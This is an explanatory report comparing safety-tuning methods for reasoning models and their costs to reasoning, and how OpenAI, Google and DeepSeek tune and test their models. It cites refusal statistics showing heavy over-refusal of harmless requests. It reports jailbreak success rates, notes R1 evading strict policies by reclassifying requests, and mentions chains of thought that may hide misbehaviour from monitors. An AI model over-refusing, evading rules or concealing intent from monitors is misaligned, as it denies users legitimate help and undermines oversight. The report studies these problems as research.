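Safety tuning with DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but halved the average reasoning score. The tuned model scored lower than the ordinary chat model that s1.1 was built on, which averaged 40.8, so ten minutes of training on eight chips had erased the score gains from reasoning training. Tuning with SafeChain lowered the score by 7 points and removed only about half of the harmful answers.

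The other two models were tested only on GPQA, the science test. DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the score of DeepSeek's distilled model by 1 point and LIMO's by 8, while LIMO's share of harmful answers rose from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent. LIMO lost reasoning ability without becoming safer, which is some evidence against the view that models lose reasoning ability in exchange for safety.

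DirectRefusal is also an unusually crude way to tune a reasoning model. It contains no harmless questions, so the training doesn't discourage the model from cutting its reasoning short on every subject. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only SFT and that RL might give different results.

### Better examples, smaller losses

In April 2025 two teams published gentler safety-tuning methods, both using R1 to write the training examples. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) began with about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates, leaving 41,000. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories, such as self-harm and privacy. The researchers wrote a policy for each category, drawing on the published rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. They gave R1 each request with the relevant policy, and R1 wrote a chain of thought and an answer. GPT-4o marked each example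 out of 10 for safety, for applying the right policy and for sound reasoning. Only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three, and the team cut these to 1,000 by repeatedly dropping examples from the most common sources and categories.

They used the 1,000 examples to fine-tune five of DeepSeek's distilled models. The table gives average scores over four safety tests and five tests of reasoning and knowledge:

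| Parameters | Safety before | Safety after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35.8 | 90.3 | 44.2 | 43.0 |
| 7 billion | 45.4 | 93.3 | 60.4 | 57.4 |
| 8 billion | 55.7 | 94.6 | 56.3 | 55.2 |
| 14 billion | 64.5 | 95.6 | 70.2 | 68.8 |
| 32 billion | 68.4 | 96.1 | 74.8 | 76.1 |

On average, safety scores rose by 40 points and reasoning scores fell by 1.1. Scores on individual tests changed much more, in both directions. On HumanEval, a programming test, the 14-billion-parameter model's score fell by 5.5 points and the 32-billion-parameter model's rose by 7.4. AIME scores fell by an average of 3.3 points, equivalent to one question.

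The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. In the two smallest models, 1,000 STAR-1 examples produced safety scores 21 points higher than all 40,000 SafeChain examples, with about the same reasoning scores. When Wang and colleagues deleted the chains of thought from their examples, leaving only the answers, safety fell by 18.5 points on average across three models. Training the 8-billion-parameter model took 45 minutes on eight workstation chips, so the method needs little compute once the examples exist.

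Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a simpler procedure in *RealSafe-R1*. They had noticed that R1 often mentioned a risk in its chain of thought and then complied. Written policies didn't reliably fix this, because R1 sometimes avoided a strict rule by reasoning that the request belonged in a more lenient category. So they chose requests that were plainly unacceptable, told R1 to refuse whenever it found a clear risk, and discarded every response without an explicit refusal. They then trained the distilled models for one pass over the remaining 15,000 examples (10,000 direct requests and 5,000 jailbreaks).

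Safety tuning probably made the models slightly less capable, although the paper's subtitle claims safety "without compromising reasoning capability". The average over its five general tests rose by about 0.7 points, but that includes a gain of about 6 points on TruthfulQA, which measures whether answers are truthful. Without TruthfulQA, the average fell by about 0.7 points. AIME scores fell for three of the five models. All five did worse on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, by 2.2 points on average. Five declines out of five would happen by luck about one time in 32.

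### Is unfamiliar writing to blame?

A distilled DeepSeek model wrote SafeChain's examples, and SafeChain did the least damage to the capability of another distilled DeepSeek model. Huang and colleagues suspected that safety examples reduce a model's capability less when they resemble its own writing. If that is right, most of the loss comes from training a model to imitate an unfamiliar style, rather than from training it to refuse.

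*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* tests this by having the model put the training examples into its own words. The model rewrites each chain of thought and each answer separately. A filter restores the original text if a rewrite runs past 5,000 tokens or if the model comments on the task instead of doing it. The researchers then use the resulting examples for ordinary SFT. They tried this on a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1, which had an average reasoning score of 57.8 and a safety score of 38.3 before this training. R1-ACT, in the last row, is another set of about 1,000 safety examples.

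| Dataset | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten text | Safety, original text | Safety, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting helped with all three datasets. It recovered 30 of the 39 points lost to DirectRefusal, but only 3 of the 17 lost to STAR-1. Every tuned model remained at least 9 points below its starting score. In a second experiment, the team kept the number of examples at 600 and varied how many of them the model had rewritten. Accuracy rose from 29.0 per cent with none rewritten to 66.4 per cent with all rewritten.

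The team also compared each tuned model's answers to mathematics problems with the untuned model's, and found that accuracy fell as the answers became less alike. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that stops solving a problem will inevitably write something unlike a correct solution, so accuracy and similarity would fall together whatever the cause.

The STAR-1 row is also hard to reconcile with the original study, in which training on the same 1,000 examples lowered scores by about 1 point instead of 17. The two studies started from different models, but the later team also used a higher learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Its rate was five times as high as Wang and colleagues' and ten times as high as Zhang and colleagues'. Some of the drop may therefore come from too high a learning rate.

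An experiment with the most damaging dataset supports this. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained three distilled DeepSeek models on DirectRefusal without any rewriting, but restricted how the weights could change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix *W* and adds a product of two much smaller ones:

*W*′ = *W* + (α/*r*) *BA*

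Here *B* has *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows, and α is a scaling factor. A smaller rank *r* lets the matrix change in fewer directions. With *r* = 1, a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix has 10,000 adjustable numbers instead of 25 million.

Rank-1 updates were enough to make the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, while keeping reasoning scores close to the originals, apart from slight drops in a few cases. Full fine-tuning changed most layers with an effective rank of roughly 40 to 100, far more than refusing seems to need. Both methods used the same unfamiliar text, so the text alone can't explain the harm to reasoning under full fine-tuning. It may harm reasoning only when training can change the model in many directions at once.

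*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of where the training examples come from from the effect of how the model learns from them. It compares three treatments on five small reasoning models, all using requests from SafeChain. In the first, the models imitated SafeChain's own responses, which another model had written. In the second, called ThinkSafe, each model wrote its own refusals under a safety instruction and then learned to imitate them through supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

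The third treatment, OPSA, uses on-policy distillation, the technique that DeepSeek adopted for V4. Here the teacher is a frozen copy of the student with an added safety instruction. Where the two copies already agree about the next token, the weights barely move. For harmless requests the teacher gets an instruction to be helpful instead. Averaged over the five models, the results in per cent were:

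| | Harmful replies | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety tuning | 54.1 | 0.7 | 68.3 |
| SafeChain responses | 41.3 | 1.6 | 63.8 |
| Self-written responses (ThinkSafe) | 17.2 | 9.9 | 64.8 |
| On-policy distillation (OPSA) | 12.5 | 7.0 | 67.9 |

Switching to self-written examples recovered only 1 of the 4.5 points lost, and switching to on-policy training recovered another 3. Fu and colleagues attribute this to which tokens drive the training. The difference between the safety-instructed teacher and the untuned model was greatest in the first ten tokens of a reply and faded after about thirty. SFT, by contrast, trains equally on every token of a long example, including the many that have nothing to do with refusing.

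Even OPSA's training signal includes a lot that is irrelevant. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *EOPSA* that about 8 per cent of tokens carry 80 per cent of the signal in this kind of training, and roughly half of that comes from changes in style, such as punctuation and common words. They filtered out these changes and stopped each answer at the point where the teacher could no longer reliably steer it back to safety. Training on the remaining tokens, about 2 per cent of the total, made the models safer, and it preserved reasoning better than training on all the tokens did.

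The treatment that made Fu and colleagues' models safest also reduced their reasoning ability the least. If declining harmful requests used up reasoning ability, the safest models should have lost the most. Most of the measured loss seems to come from side effects of the tuning, and foreign text is only one cause of these.

### Safety tuning with RL

These experiments mostly replace or refine SFT, so they provide little evidence about the RL that DeepSeek used. *SAVeR²* provides some because it includes plain RL as a comparison. It reports results for three distilled DeepSeek models trained with GRPO and with PPO, using a single reward for whether the response was safe. The table gives average scores on tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge.

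| | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety tuning | 45.9 | 65.5 | 73.4 |
| PPO, one safety reward | 44.1 | 62.1 | 72.2 |
| GRPO, one safety reward | 44.2 | 61.8 | 72.5 |
| SAVeR² | 47.4 | 64.8 | 73.8 |

Plain GRPO lowered capability scores by 1 to 4 points, far less than SFT on DirectRefusal and about as much as SFT on STAR-1. Simple safety RL therefore seems to reduce capability modestly. GRPO is cheaper to run than PPO and was no worse in this respect.

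The SAVeR² method is designed to remove the remaining loss in capability. It begins with a small round of SFT on 100 examples, in which the chain of thought contains an assessment of the request, an explanation of the harm, a refusal and a safer suggestion. The researchers then select training prompts by having the model answer each candidate several times. They discard the prompts it already handles well and favour those of medium difficulty, because GRPO provides no training signal when all the answers in a group earn the same reward.

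The main training stage uses GRPO, and GPT-4o gives each response four safety scores. These measure whether the chain of thought assesses the risk, whether anything in the response is harmful, whether the reasoning and the answer agree, and whether the answer offers some legitimate help. The model also trains on mathematics, programming and other reasoning problems during this stage.

At each step, the method checks whether the safety update would work against the reasoning update. Let *s* be the change to the weights that would most improve the safety score, and *r* the change that would most improve the reasoning score. If their inner product *s*·*r* is negative, they conflict, and the method removes the conflicting part of *s*:

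*s*′ = *s* − (min(0, *s*·*r*) / ‖*r*‖²) *r*

If a model has only two weights, with *r* = (1, 0) and *s* = (−1, 2), the inner product is −1, so *s*′ = (−1, 2) + (1, 0) = (0, 2). This removes the part of the safety update that would have lowered the first weight and keeps the rest. If *s* and *r* don't conflict, *s*′ equals *s*. To avoid removing too much of the safety update, the method also picks the reasoning problems that conflict least with it.

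This protects reasoning only to a first approximation, for small steps and for problems like those in the batch. *SAVeR²* proves a limit on the tax that remains:

*T* ≤ (*L*/2) Σₜ ηₜ² ‖*d*ₜ‖²

where ηₜ is the learning rate at step *t*, *d*ₜ is the combined update, and *L* reflects how sharply the reasoning score can curve as the weights change. The learning rate is squared, so halving it and taking twice as many steps of the same kind would halve the limit. That fits the suspicion that high learning rates inflated the tax in some of the SFT studies.

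The results are good, but they don't quite show that safety tuning left the models as capable as before. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 39.8 to 33.7 on LiveCodeBench, a substantial loss that is hard to see in the average because the model gained on other tests. And because the model practised reasoning during safety tuning, any improvement may come from the practice. When the researchers left out the reasoning problems, that model scored 2.5 points lower on MATH-500 and 3.6 points lower on LiveCodeBench. When they left out the correction to the safety update, it scored 2.5 and 1.2 points lower. The simple step of mixing in reasoning problems, which DeepSeek also took in R1's final stage, therefore helped at least as much as the more sophisticated correction.

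The researchers also applied SAVeR² to the full 671-billion-parameter R1, training it for 500 steps on 1,024 Huawei chips. On a safety test for reasoning models, the share of safe final answers rose from 94.6 to 98.8 per cent, and the share of chains of thought that correctly identified the risk rose from 38.0 to 73.0 per cent. R1's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 86.6 to 85.3. This is the most direct evidence about R1 itself, and it suggests that the model could have become safer while losing about 1 point on MMLU. But MMLU was the only capability test in that comparison, and R1 is known mainly for mathematics and programming.

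### Refusing harmless requests

A tax defined by reasoning scores misses over-refusal, because few mathematics problems sound dangerous. *SAVeR²* compares several tuned versions of the 7-billion-parameter distilled model on three sets of harmless requests, most of which resemble harmful ones:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Safe replies to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled model, untuned | 4.7% | 51.7% |
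| SafeChain | 2.0% | 59.3% |
| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 94.3% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 64.7% | 97.1% |
| SAVeR², without harmless lookalikes in training | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| SAVeR², with harmless lookalikes in training | 22.3% | 96.1% |

Every method that made the model reliably safe also made it refuse many harmless requests. The general safety scores that *SAVeR²* reports for this model match those of the version that refused almost half of the harmless requests. Training on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones cut that rate to 22 per cent, still nearly five times the untuned model's rate, and lowered the safety score by 3 points.

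RealSafe-R1 does worst here, and its developers' own tests also show this. On the harmless half of XSTest, the 7-billion-parameter model fully answered 90.0 per cent of requests before tuning and 9.6 per cent afterwards. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the share fell from 94.0 to 79.2 per cent. Zhang and colleagues call this a "slight increase" in refusals, which understates the change in both models. The result isn't surprising, because their training set contains only requests that the model should refuse.

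Ordinary users would meet fewer refusals than these tests suggest, since most of their requests don't sound dangerous. But safety tuning can also make a model refuse harmless requests with more natural wording. After Fu and colleagues trained their smallest distilled DeepSeek model on its own refusals, the share of these requests it refused rose from 0.5 to 27 per cent. OPSA, which trains on harmless requests with a helpful teacher, reduced the figure to 9 per cent.

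A model can learn to refuse from very few examples. In the study of distribution-grounded refinement, ten STAR-1 examples raised s1.1's average safety score from 38.3 to 98.2, about as high as 1,000 examples did. The model then answered only 30 per cent of XSTest's harmless requests, compared with 49 per cent after the full set. With R1-ACT, whose full set includes harmless requests, it answered 44 per cent after ten harmful examples and 81 per cent after all 959. The researchers conclude that safety tuning mostly activates knowledge a model already has. Teaching a model when not to refuse probably takes more examples.

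Wang and colleagues tried adding harmless requests to STAR-1, a set of 1,000 harmful ones. GPT-4o wrote harmless variants of the originals, R1 answered them, and 915 examples passed a check. Adding these raised the share of harmless XSTest requests answered by two models from 68.9 to 78.1 per cent. Safety fell from 94.0 to 90.3 per cent, and reasoning scores rose by about 1 point. In this case, the models refused fewer harmless requests but handled harmful ones less safely, with no loss of reasoning ability.

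### Whether the repairs survive jailbreaks

Most of these methods also improve resistance to jailbreaks, which matters because plain harmful requests were never R1's main weakness. STAR-1 raised the 32-billion-parameter model's rate of safe replies to 250 jailbreak prompts from 58.4 to 93.6 per cent. On another test, *SAVeR²* reports that attacks succeeded on average 13 per cent of the time against STAR-1, 6 per cent against RealSafe-R1 and 3 per cent against its own model.

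Such results need to be read alongside over-refusal, because a model that refuses nearly everything is hard to jailbreak. Under one adaptive attack, the smallest RealSafe-R1 model had an almost perfect harmfulness score of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it also refused 72 per cent of XSTest's harmless requests. The 32-billion-parameter version remained much more useful and scored 0.27 under the same attack, which is a large improvement on 0.73 but still leaves a lot of harm.

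Gentler training seems to preserve some reasoning in exchange for weaker jailbreak resistance. Training the 32-billion-parameter s1.1 on DirectRefusal examples that it had rewritten in its own words left its reasoning score 13 points higher than training on the original text did. But safe replies to jailbreaks fell from 91.6 to 82.0 per cent, so the failure rate roughly doubled. Xue and Mirzasoleiman didn't test jailbreaks because, they said, resisting them usually takes defences beyond safety tuning. The near-zero loss of reasoning they found may therefore reflect only part of what it takes to make a model safe.

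Fu and colleagues ran the most informative test, because they measured both the attacks' average success rate and the share of harmful tasks for which at least one attempt worked. After OPSA, the average success rate of a collection of human-written jailbreaks against the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was only 0.7 per cent, but at least one jailbreak still worked for 61.6 per cent of the tasks. For the other four models, that share was between 96 and 100 per cent. Against an attack that adapts to the model's replies, OPSA reduced the average success rate in all five models, but only to between 13 and 34 per cent, and three of the five did worse than after ThinkSafe.

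These repairs make casual misuse harder, but they don't stop a persistent attacker. None of these studies measured how much reasoning ability a model would lose if tuning alone were used to stop one.

### What o1 and R1 can show

The AIME, a mathematics competition, gives the clearest comparison between companies. OpenAI's o1 scored 79.2 per cent on the 2024 competition and R1 scored 79.8, a difference of less than a fifth of one question. In DeepSeek's jailbreak test, o1 gave unsafe answers about one-seventh as often as R1. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* rates the safety of the model on its own as only "moderate", comparable to that of GPT-4o, which is much weaker at mathematics.

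o1 has firm safeguards and a mathematics score near 80, so a model can be good at mathematics without being easy to jailbreak. DeepSeek therefore can't defend R1's weakness as an unavoidable consequence of its performance.

Comparing the two models can't show that safety tuning left o1's score unchanged, because that requires o1's score before the tuning, which OpenAI hasn't published. If the untuned model would have scored 84 per cent, for example, then safety tuning lowered its score by about 5 points, even though the two finished models score about the same. OpenAI could have offset that loss with a better base model, more data or more computing power, while a developer with a smaller budget might have had to accept the lower score.

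The comparison also doesn't show how o1 got its advantage. Part of it may come from external filters, which don't change how a model solves equations. o1 also declined half of DeepSeek's plain questions, so the tradeoff may have been more refusals rather than weaker mathematics.

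## How do OpenAI and Google tune their models for safety?

OpenAI teaches its reasoning models the text of its safety policies, then has another model score their answers against that text. Google also combines supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, but its model cards give less detail about how often its models fail. In a July 2026 test by FAR.AI, OpenAI's model was far harder to jailbreak than Google's even though Google is richer, so a large budget evidently doesn't guarantee strong safeguards.

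### Training on the policy itself

In most safety tuning, developers write a policy, use it to label examples, and train the model on those examples without showing it the policy, so the model has to infer the rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that this makes learning inefficient and leads models to draw the line between answering and refusing in the wrong place. It introduces a method that puts the policy into the training data, and OpenAI used this method for o1 and the rest of its o-series reasoning models.

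OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. DeepSeek also taught R1 to reason before training it for harmlessness, so this order can't by itself explain why o1 resists attacks better.

The next step is to create examples for SFT. OpenAI sorts its safety prompts into categories, such as privacy and illicit wrongdoing, and each category has its own written policy. OpenAI gives the reasoning model a prompt and the relevant policy. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, then an answer. A judge model that also has the policy scores each result, and OpenAI discards the bad ones.

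OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompt and keeps everything else, so each finished example consists of a request, a chain of thought that applies a rule that isn't in the request, and an answer. To reproduce this reasoning, the model has to store the content of the policy in its weights. It can later recall the right rule without needing pages of policy in every conversation. People write the policies, but nobody has to write or label the answers, which avoids much of the labour that makes safety data expensive.

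In the final stage, RL, the model answers more prompts and the judge scores the answers against the policy. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches AI safety, explains that this resembles RL from human feedback, with an AI in place of the human labellers. The model has already learned to refuse during the SFT stage, so RL has refusals to reinforce.

OpenAI scored only GPT-5's final answers for safety, as Yuan and colleagues explain, while DeepSeek's safety reward model also scored R1's chain of thought. Penalising bad reasoning, as DeepSeek did, may teach a model to write innocent-looking reasoning and misbehave anyway. This would be a bigger problem for OpenAI, because it hides the raw chain of thought from users and monitors it for signs of deception.

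### What deliberative alignment achieved

In OpenAI's published example of the method, a user disguised a request for payment methods that the police couldn't trace. In its chain of thought, o1 worked out the real request, wrote that the user was "effectively tricking me", found the relevant policy and refused. The models that Yong and Bach studied also identified criminal requests as such, but then generated excuses for complying. A chain of thought can evidently help a model refuse or comply, depending on what its training rewarded.

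OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on two public tests, StrongREJECT for jailbreaks and XSTest for over-refusal. It reports that o1 had a better trade-off between resisting jailbreaks and avoiding over-refusal than the other models, and that it scored about as high as possible on many of OpenAI's hardest safety tests. The training also worked on kinds of requests it hadn't covered.

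This comparison can't isolate the effect of deliberative alignment, because o1 differs from the other three models in much more than its safety tuning. Better evidence comes from STAR-1, a similar method on a tiny scale, which worked much less well without the chains of thought. Reasoning about policy therefore seems to make the training more effective. STAR-1 also suggests that the approach isn't expensive, although OpenAI's full version, with its own data and a stage of RL, surely costs more.

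A model that reasons about rules can also reason its way around them, and Zhang and colleagues found that R1 did this with strict policies. OpenAI's judge should penalise such evasions during RL, provided it doesn't accept the same reasoning.

In DeepSeek's tests, o1 refused half of the plain questions. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim about over-refusal, because OpenAI tested harmless requests, while DeepSeek's questions were mostly about harmful subjects. OpenAI had taught o1 to decide whether to comply or refuse, and o1 often refused in doubtful cases.

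### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI moved to what it calls safe completions with GPT-5 in August 2025. Yuan and colleagues kept the structure of deliberative alignment but changed the policy, the SFT examples and the reward.

Under the old policy on illicit behaviour, the model had to refuse if a prompt sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or came too close to doing so. Under the new one, the test is whether the reply would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". A user who asks how car thieves work can now get a broad overview of well-known methods, but not a usable guide. The model must still refuse someone who announces a plan to blow up a building, even if the information requested is general enough that the policy would otherwise allow it.

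OpenAI creates the SFT examples by telling the model to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal with an explanation and suggested alternatives. RL then uses the reward described earlier, which multiplies helpfulness by safety. Responses with minor violations lose only part of the safety score.

Yuan and colleagues tested the change on two versions of a model similar to o4-mini. They trained one to refuse and the other to give safe completions, and kept the architecture, the other training data and the amount of safety training the same. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, though these two models differ in many other ways. Three to five people who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy judged each pair of replies to 2,000 prompts from ChatGPT users about illicit behaviour.

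| Model | Replies judged safe | Judged the more helpful of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Test model, trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
| Test model, trained for safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The reviewers found the new models much more helpful and slightly safer. The share of replies in the lowest safety category fell by a third in the controlled comparison and by half from o3 to GPT-5.

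OpenAI also had a reasoning model grade replies to about 9,000 prompts. GPT-5 gave safe replies more often than o3 did, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. In the controlled experiment, however, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it roughly unchanged elsewhere, with a small decline on malicious requests for help with illicit acts. Most of GPT-5's improvement on malicious prompts therefore probably came from other changes.

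GPT-5's remaining failures were milder than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, some of them harmless but similar to dangerous ones, the grader rated 42.7 per cent of o3's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's. A simple attack success rate would count all of these failures equally.

OpenAI's helpfulness scores warrant more caution. Safe-completion training raised the average score on malicious prompts by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4. But a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with some safety education scores 2, so a model could gain a point by adding safety education to its refusals. That has some value for a user in distress, but it's a smaller improvement than the increase in score suggests.

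Both test models got the same amount of safety training, so the gains in the controlled experiment came from a better policy and a better reward. OpenAI needed mainly researchers' time to produce them. A company could adopt the published reward formula without increasing its computing bill much, and DeepSeek already had separate models for scoring helpfulness and safety. The experiment provides little evidence about the safety tax because it measured helpfulness on safety-related prompts, not on mathematics or programming.

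### What OpenAI reports about its 2026 models

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) appeared in July with three models, the largest of which is Sol. OpenAI ran the main content and jailbreak tests on the bare models. Sol did about as well as the earlier GPT-5.5 on difficult prompts drawn from real use, except those involving gore. It was also about as resistant as GPT-5.5 to jailbreaks that adapt over several turns of conversation.

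OpenAI also simulated a release, because tests with difficult prompts don't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. It took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final reply to each, and counted how many of the new replies broke its policies. It predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of replies and that bad replies about mental health would fall from 0.03 to 0.02 per cent. These low rates are reassuring about typical use, but they are weak evidence of how well Sol resists jailbreaks, because hardly any typical users attempt them.

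OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a larger change in the model itself. OpenAI added training in which automated attackers search for weaknesses and the model learns to resist what they find. One attacker, GPT-Red, is a model that OpenAI trained with RL to discover new attacks. OpenAI says Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

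That comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage over earlier GPT models. OpenAI's system card says attackers had designed the fixed jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. To reduce the risk that Astra had only learned to resist the attackers it trained against, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker not used in training. Astra also did better than earlier models against adaptive attackers quite unlike those used in training, which is stronger evidence that its resistance to jailbreaks generalizes.

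OpenAI says that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and also refused fewer harmless ones. If so, this differs from many of the small-scale studies, where safer models usually refused more. Astra also resisted 99.79 per cent of attempts to redirect it with planted instructions, up from 96.23 per cent, so about one-eighteenth as many succeeded.

OpenAI had more trouble with its next release, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, which came out on 17 November with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's admission that it had seen "regressions in jailbreak resistance" and had adjusted what both models refuse in high-risk areas. He credits the company for reporting this plainly and describes the problem as partly mitigated.

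SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an example of what can go wrong. SecureBio, an independent group that tests models for biological risks, measured whether an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra would help someone evade the safety screening of DNA orders. With OpenAI's biological filters switched off, the model refused 2.1 per cent of the requests. Earlier OpenAI models tested in the same way had refused all of them.

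SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions of the model a week later. The updated model refused every request even with the filters off. The versions with full safeguards had refused every request throughout, so the safeguards would have protected ordinary users on this test even without the update.

Despite OpenAI's money and experience, one version of its model lost almost all of the previous version's refusals on a dangerous subject. The company could correct this because it had given outsiders access to a version without filters and had time to act on what they found. The same mistake in an open-weight model would be much harder to correct after release, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

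### Google's method

Google uses many of the same methods as OpenAI to tune its models for safety. Google (2026) says in its latest update on responsible AI that it uses both SFT and RL to align its models with its content safety policies, and adds filters and special instructions outside the model. For Gemini 2.5, some of the scores in RL came from critics, which are models that grade other models' answers. OpenAI also uses model-based scoring, but Google used human feedback as well.

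Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) claims that this family of models kept robust safety scores while improving "dramatically" in helpfulness and tone over Gemini 2.0 and 1.5. Google emphasises these gains more than any improvement in safety, and they are a real achievement if safety stayed the same.

Google also attacks its own models automatically. Its *Responsibility & Safety* page describes an internal team that constantly attacks Gemini in realistic ways. Google says this has made Gemini much better protected against instructions planted in material it reads. OpenAI uses GPT-Red to train against the same weakness. Protection against planted instructions doesn't necessarily make a model better at refusing to help a user commit a crime.

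The measurements in Google's recent model cards are hard to use. For example, the *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card reports that a measure of safety violations in text rose by 1.17 percentage points compared with Gemini 3.6 Flash. Google DeepMind, the Google division that develops Gemini, considers the two models similar in safety and describes unjustified refusals as low.

Whether a rise of 1.17 points is small depends on the starting rate. If Gemini 3.6 Flash broke the policies in 20 per cent of the tests, its successor did so in 21.17 per cent, which hardly matters. If the old rate was 1 per cent, the new one is 2.17 per cent, more than double. Small rises could also add up over several models without any single model card looking alarming. OpenAI's production benchmarks at least give a score for each model, but they use OpenAI's own prompts and can't be compared with Google's results.

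Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports its results in the same relative form. These results come from automated tests, without human evaluation or red-teaming. The card refers readers to the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) for the safety policies and testing approach. A separate report covers severe risks from Gemini 3 Pro, including those involving chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind used expert surveys, published research and its own judgement to identify the most worrying scenarios, and acknowledges that its estimates of harm are highly uncertain.

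Google has also been slow to publish at times. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Gemini 2.5 Pro was available without a model card, although the company had promised governments that it would disclose its models' capabilities and risks. A spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

When the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card appeared, AI governance expert Kevin Bankston called it "meager" and "worrisome", according to Fortune. He thought the missing red-teaming results might mean Google hadn't finished its safety tests. He also suggested a more innocent explanation: Google was still calling the model a preview, and might now wait to publish such results until a model was available to all its users. Google's statement doesn't directly support either explanation, but Google did say in it that testing took place before release.

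### The three companies compared

DeepSeek's methods fall somewhere between the older approach and OpenAI's. DeepSeek wrote safety guidelines, but R1 learned from a reward model trained on labels rather than directly from the guidelines.

| | OpenAI | Google | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy | A policy for each category, which the model learns | Content safety policies that guide SFT and RL | Guidelines for labelling R1's safety data |
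| Safety data | Written by a model from the policies, amount not stated | Used in SFT and RL, amount not stated | 106,000 labelled replies and 12,000 RL prompts for R1 |
| Source of the safety reward | A judge model with access to the policy | Human feedback and model critics | A reward model for R1, and self-grading against written criteria for V4's open-ended tasks |
| Red-teaming | Staff, outside testers and automated attackers | Internal experts and automated attacks | Jailbreak tests of R1, and tests of V4 Pro that it commissioned from Concordia AI |
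| Published safety results | Scores for bare models in the system cards | Changes from an earlier model, plus reports on severe risks | A detailed report on R1, eight months after release, and none in the V4 report |

DeepSeek has in some ways been the most open of the three about how it trained a model. The R1 paper gives the number of safety prompts, the length of the final stage and the settings of the RL algorithm. OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra describe training in a few general paragraphs and give no such figures, so readers can't tell from these documents whether OpenAI used more safety examples than DeepSeek.

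OpenAI is much more open about testing. When it releases a model, it publishes safety results, including regressions, and it lets outside groups publish their findings. Its system cards still have gaps. In his review of the GPT-5.6 card, Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI leaves out a lot of what Anthropic includes.

The biggest known difference between OpenAI's method and DeepSeek's is that OpenAI teaches its models the safety policy itself and checks their answers against it. DeepSeek could do this cheaply, since R1 generated the examples for STAR-1. The next biggest difference is probably how much effort goes into finding and correcting failures before release, which is harder to do cheaply.

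### What money can buy

OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek don't appear to publish their total spending on safety. The closest figure comes from OpenAI, which says it used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in an area, so an attacker can reuse it.

DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU hours to post-train R1 and R1-Zero, but on H800 chips, which are about three times as fast as A100s at this kind of arithmetic. OpenAI's 700,000 A100 hours are therefore equivalent to roughly 233,000 H800 hours. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed, OpenAI's search would have cost about $470,000, compared with $294,000 for DeepSeek's post-training. That is more than sixty times the rough estimate of $7,000 for R1's harmlessness RL.

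OpenAI's sum is for testing a 2026 model, while DeepSeek's is for tuning one from early 2025. Both sums leave out salaries, which are likely to be OpenAI's larger expense. Still, OpenAI spent more looking for one kind of weakness in one family of models than DeepSeek spent on computing for R1's entire post-training. An expense like OpenAI's would probably matter to a company whose main selling point is low cost, though it would be small compared with the roughly $6 million that DeepSeek spent on the base model.

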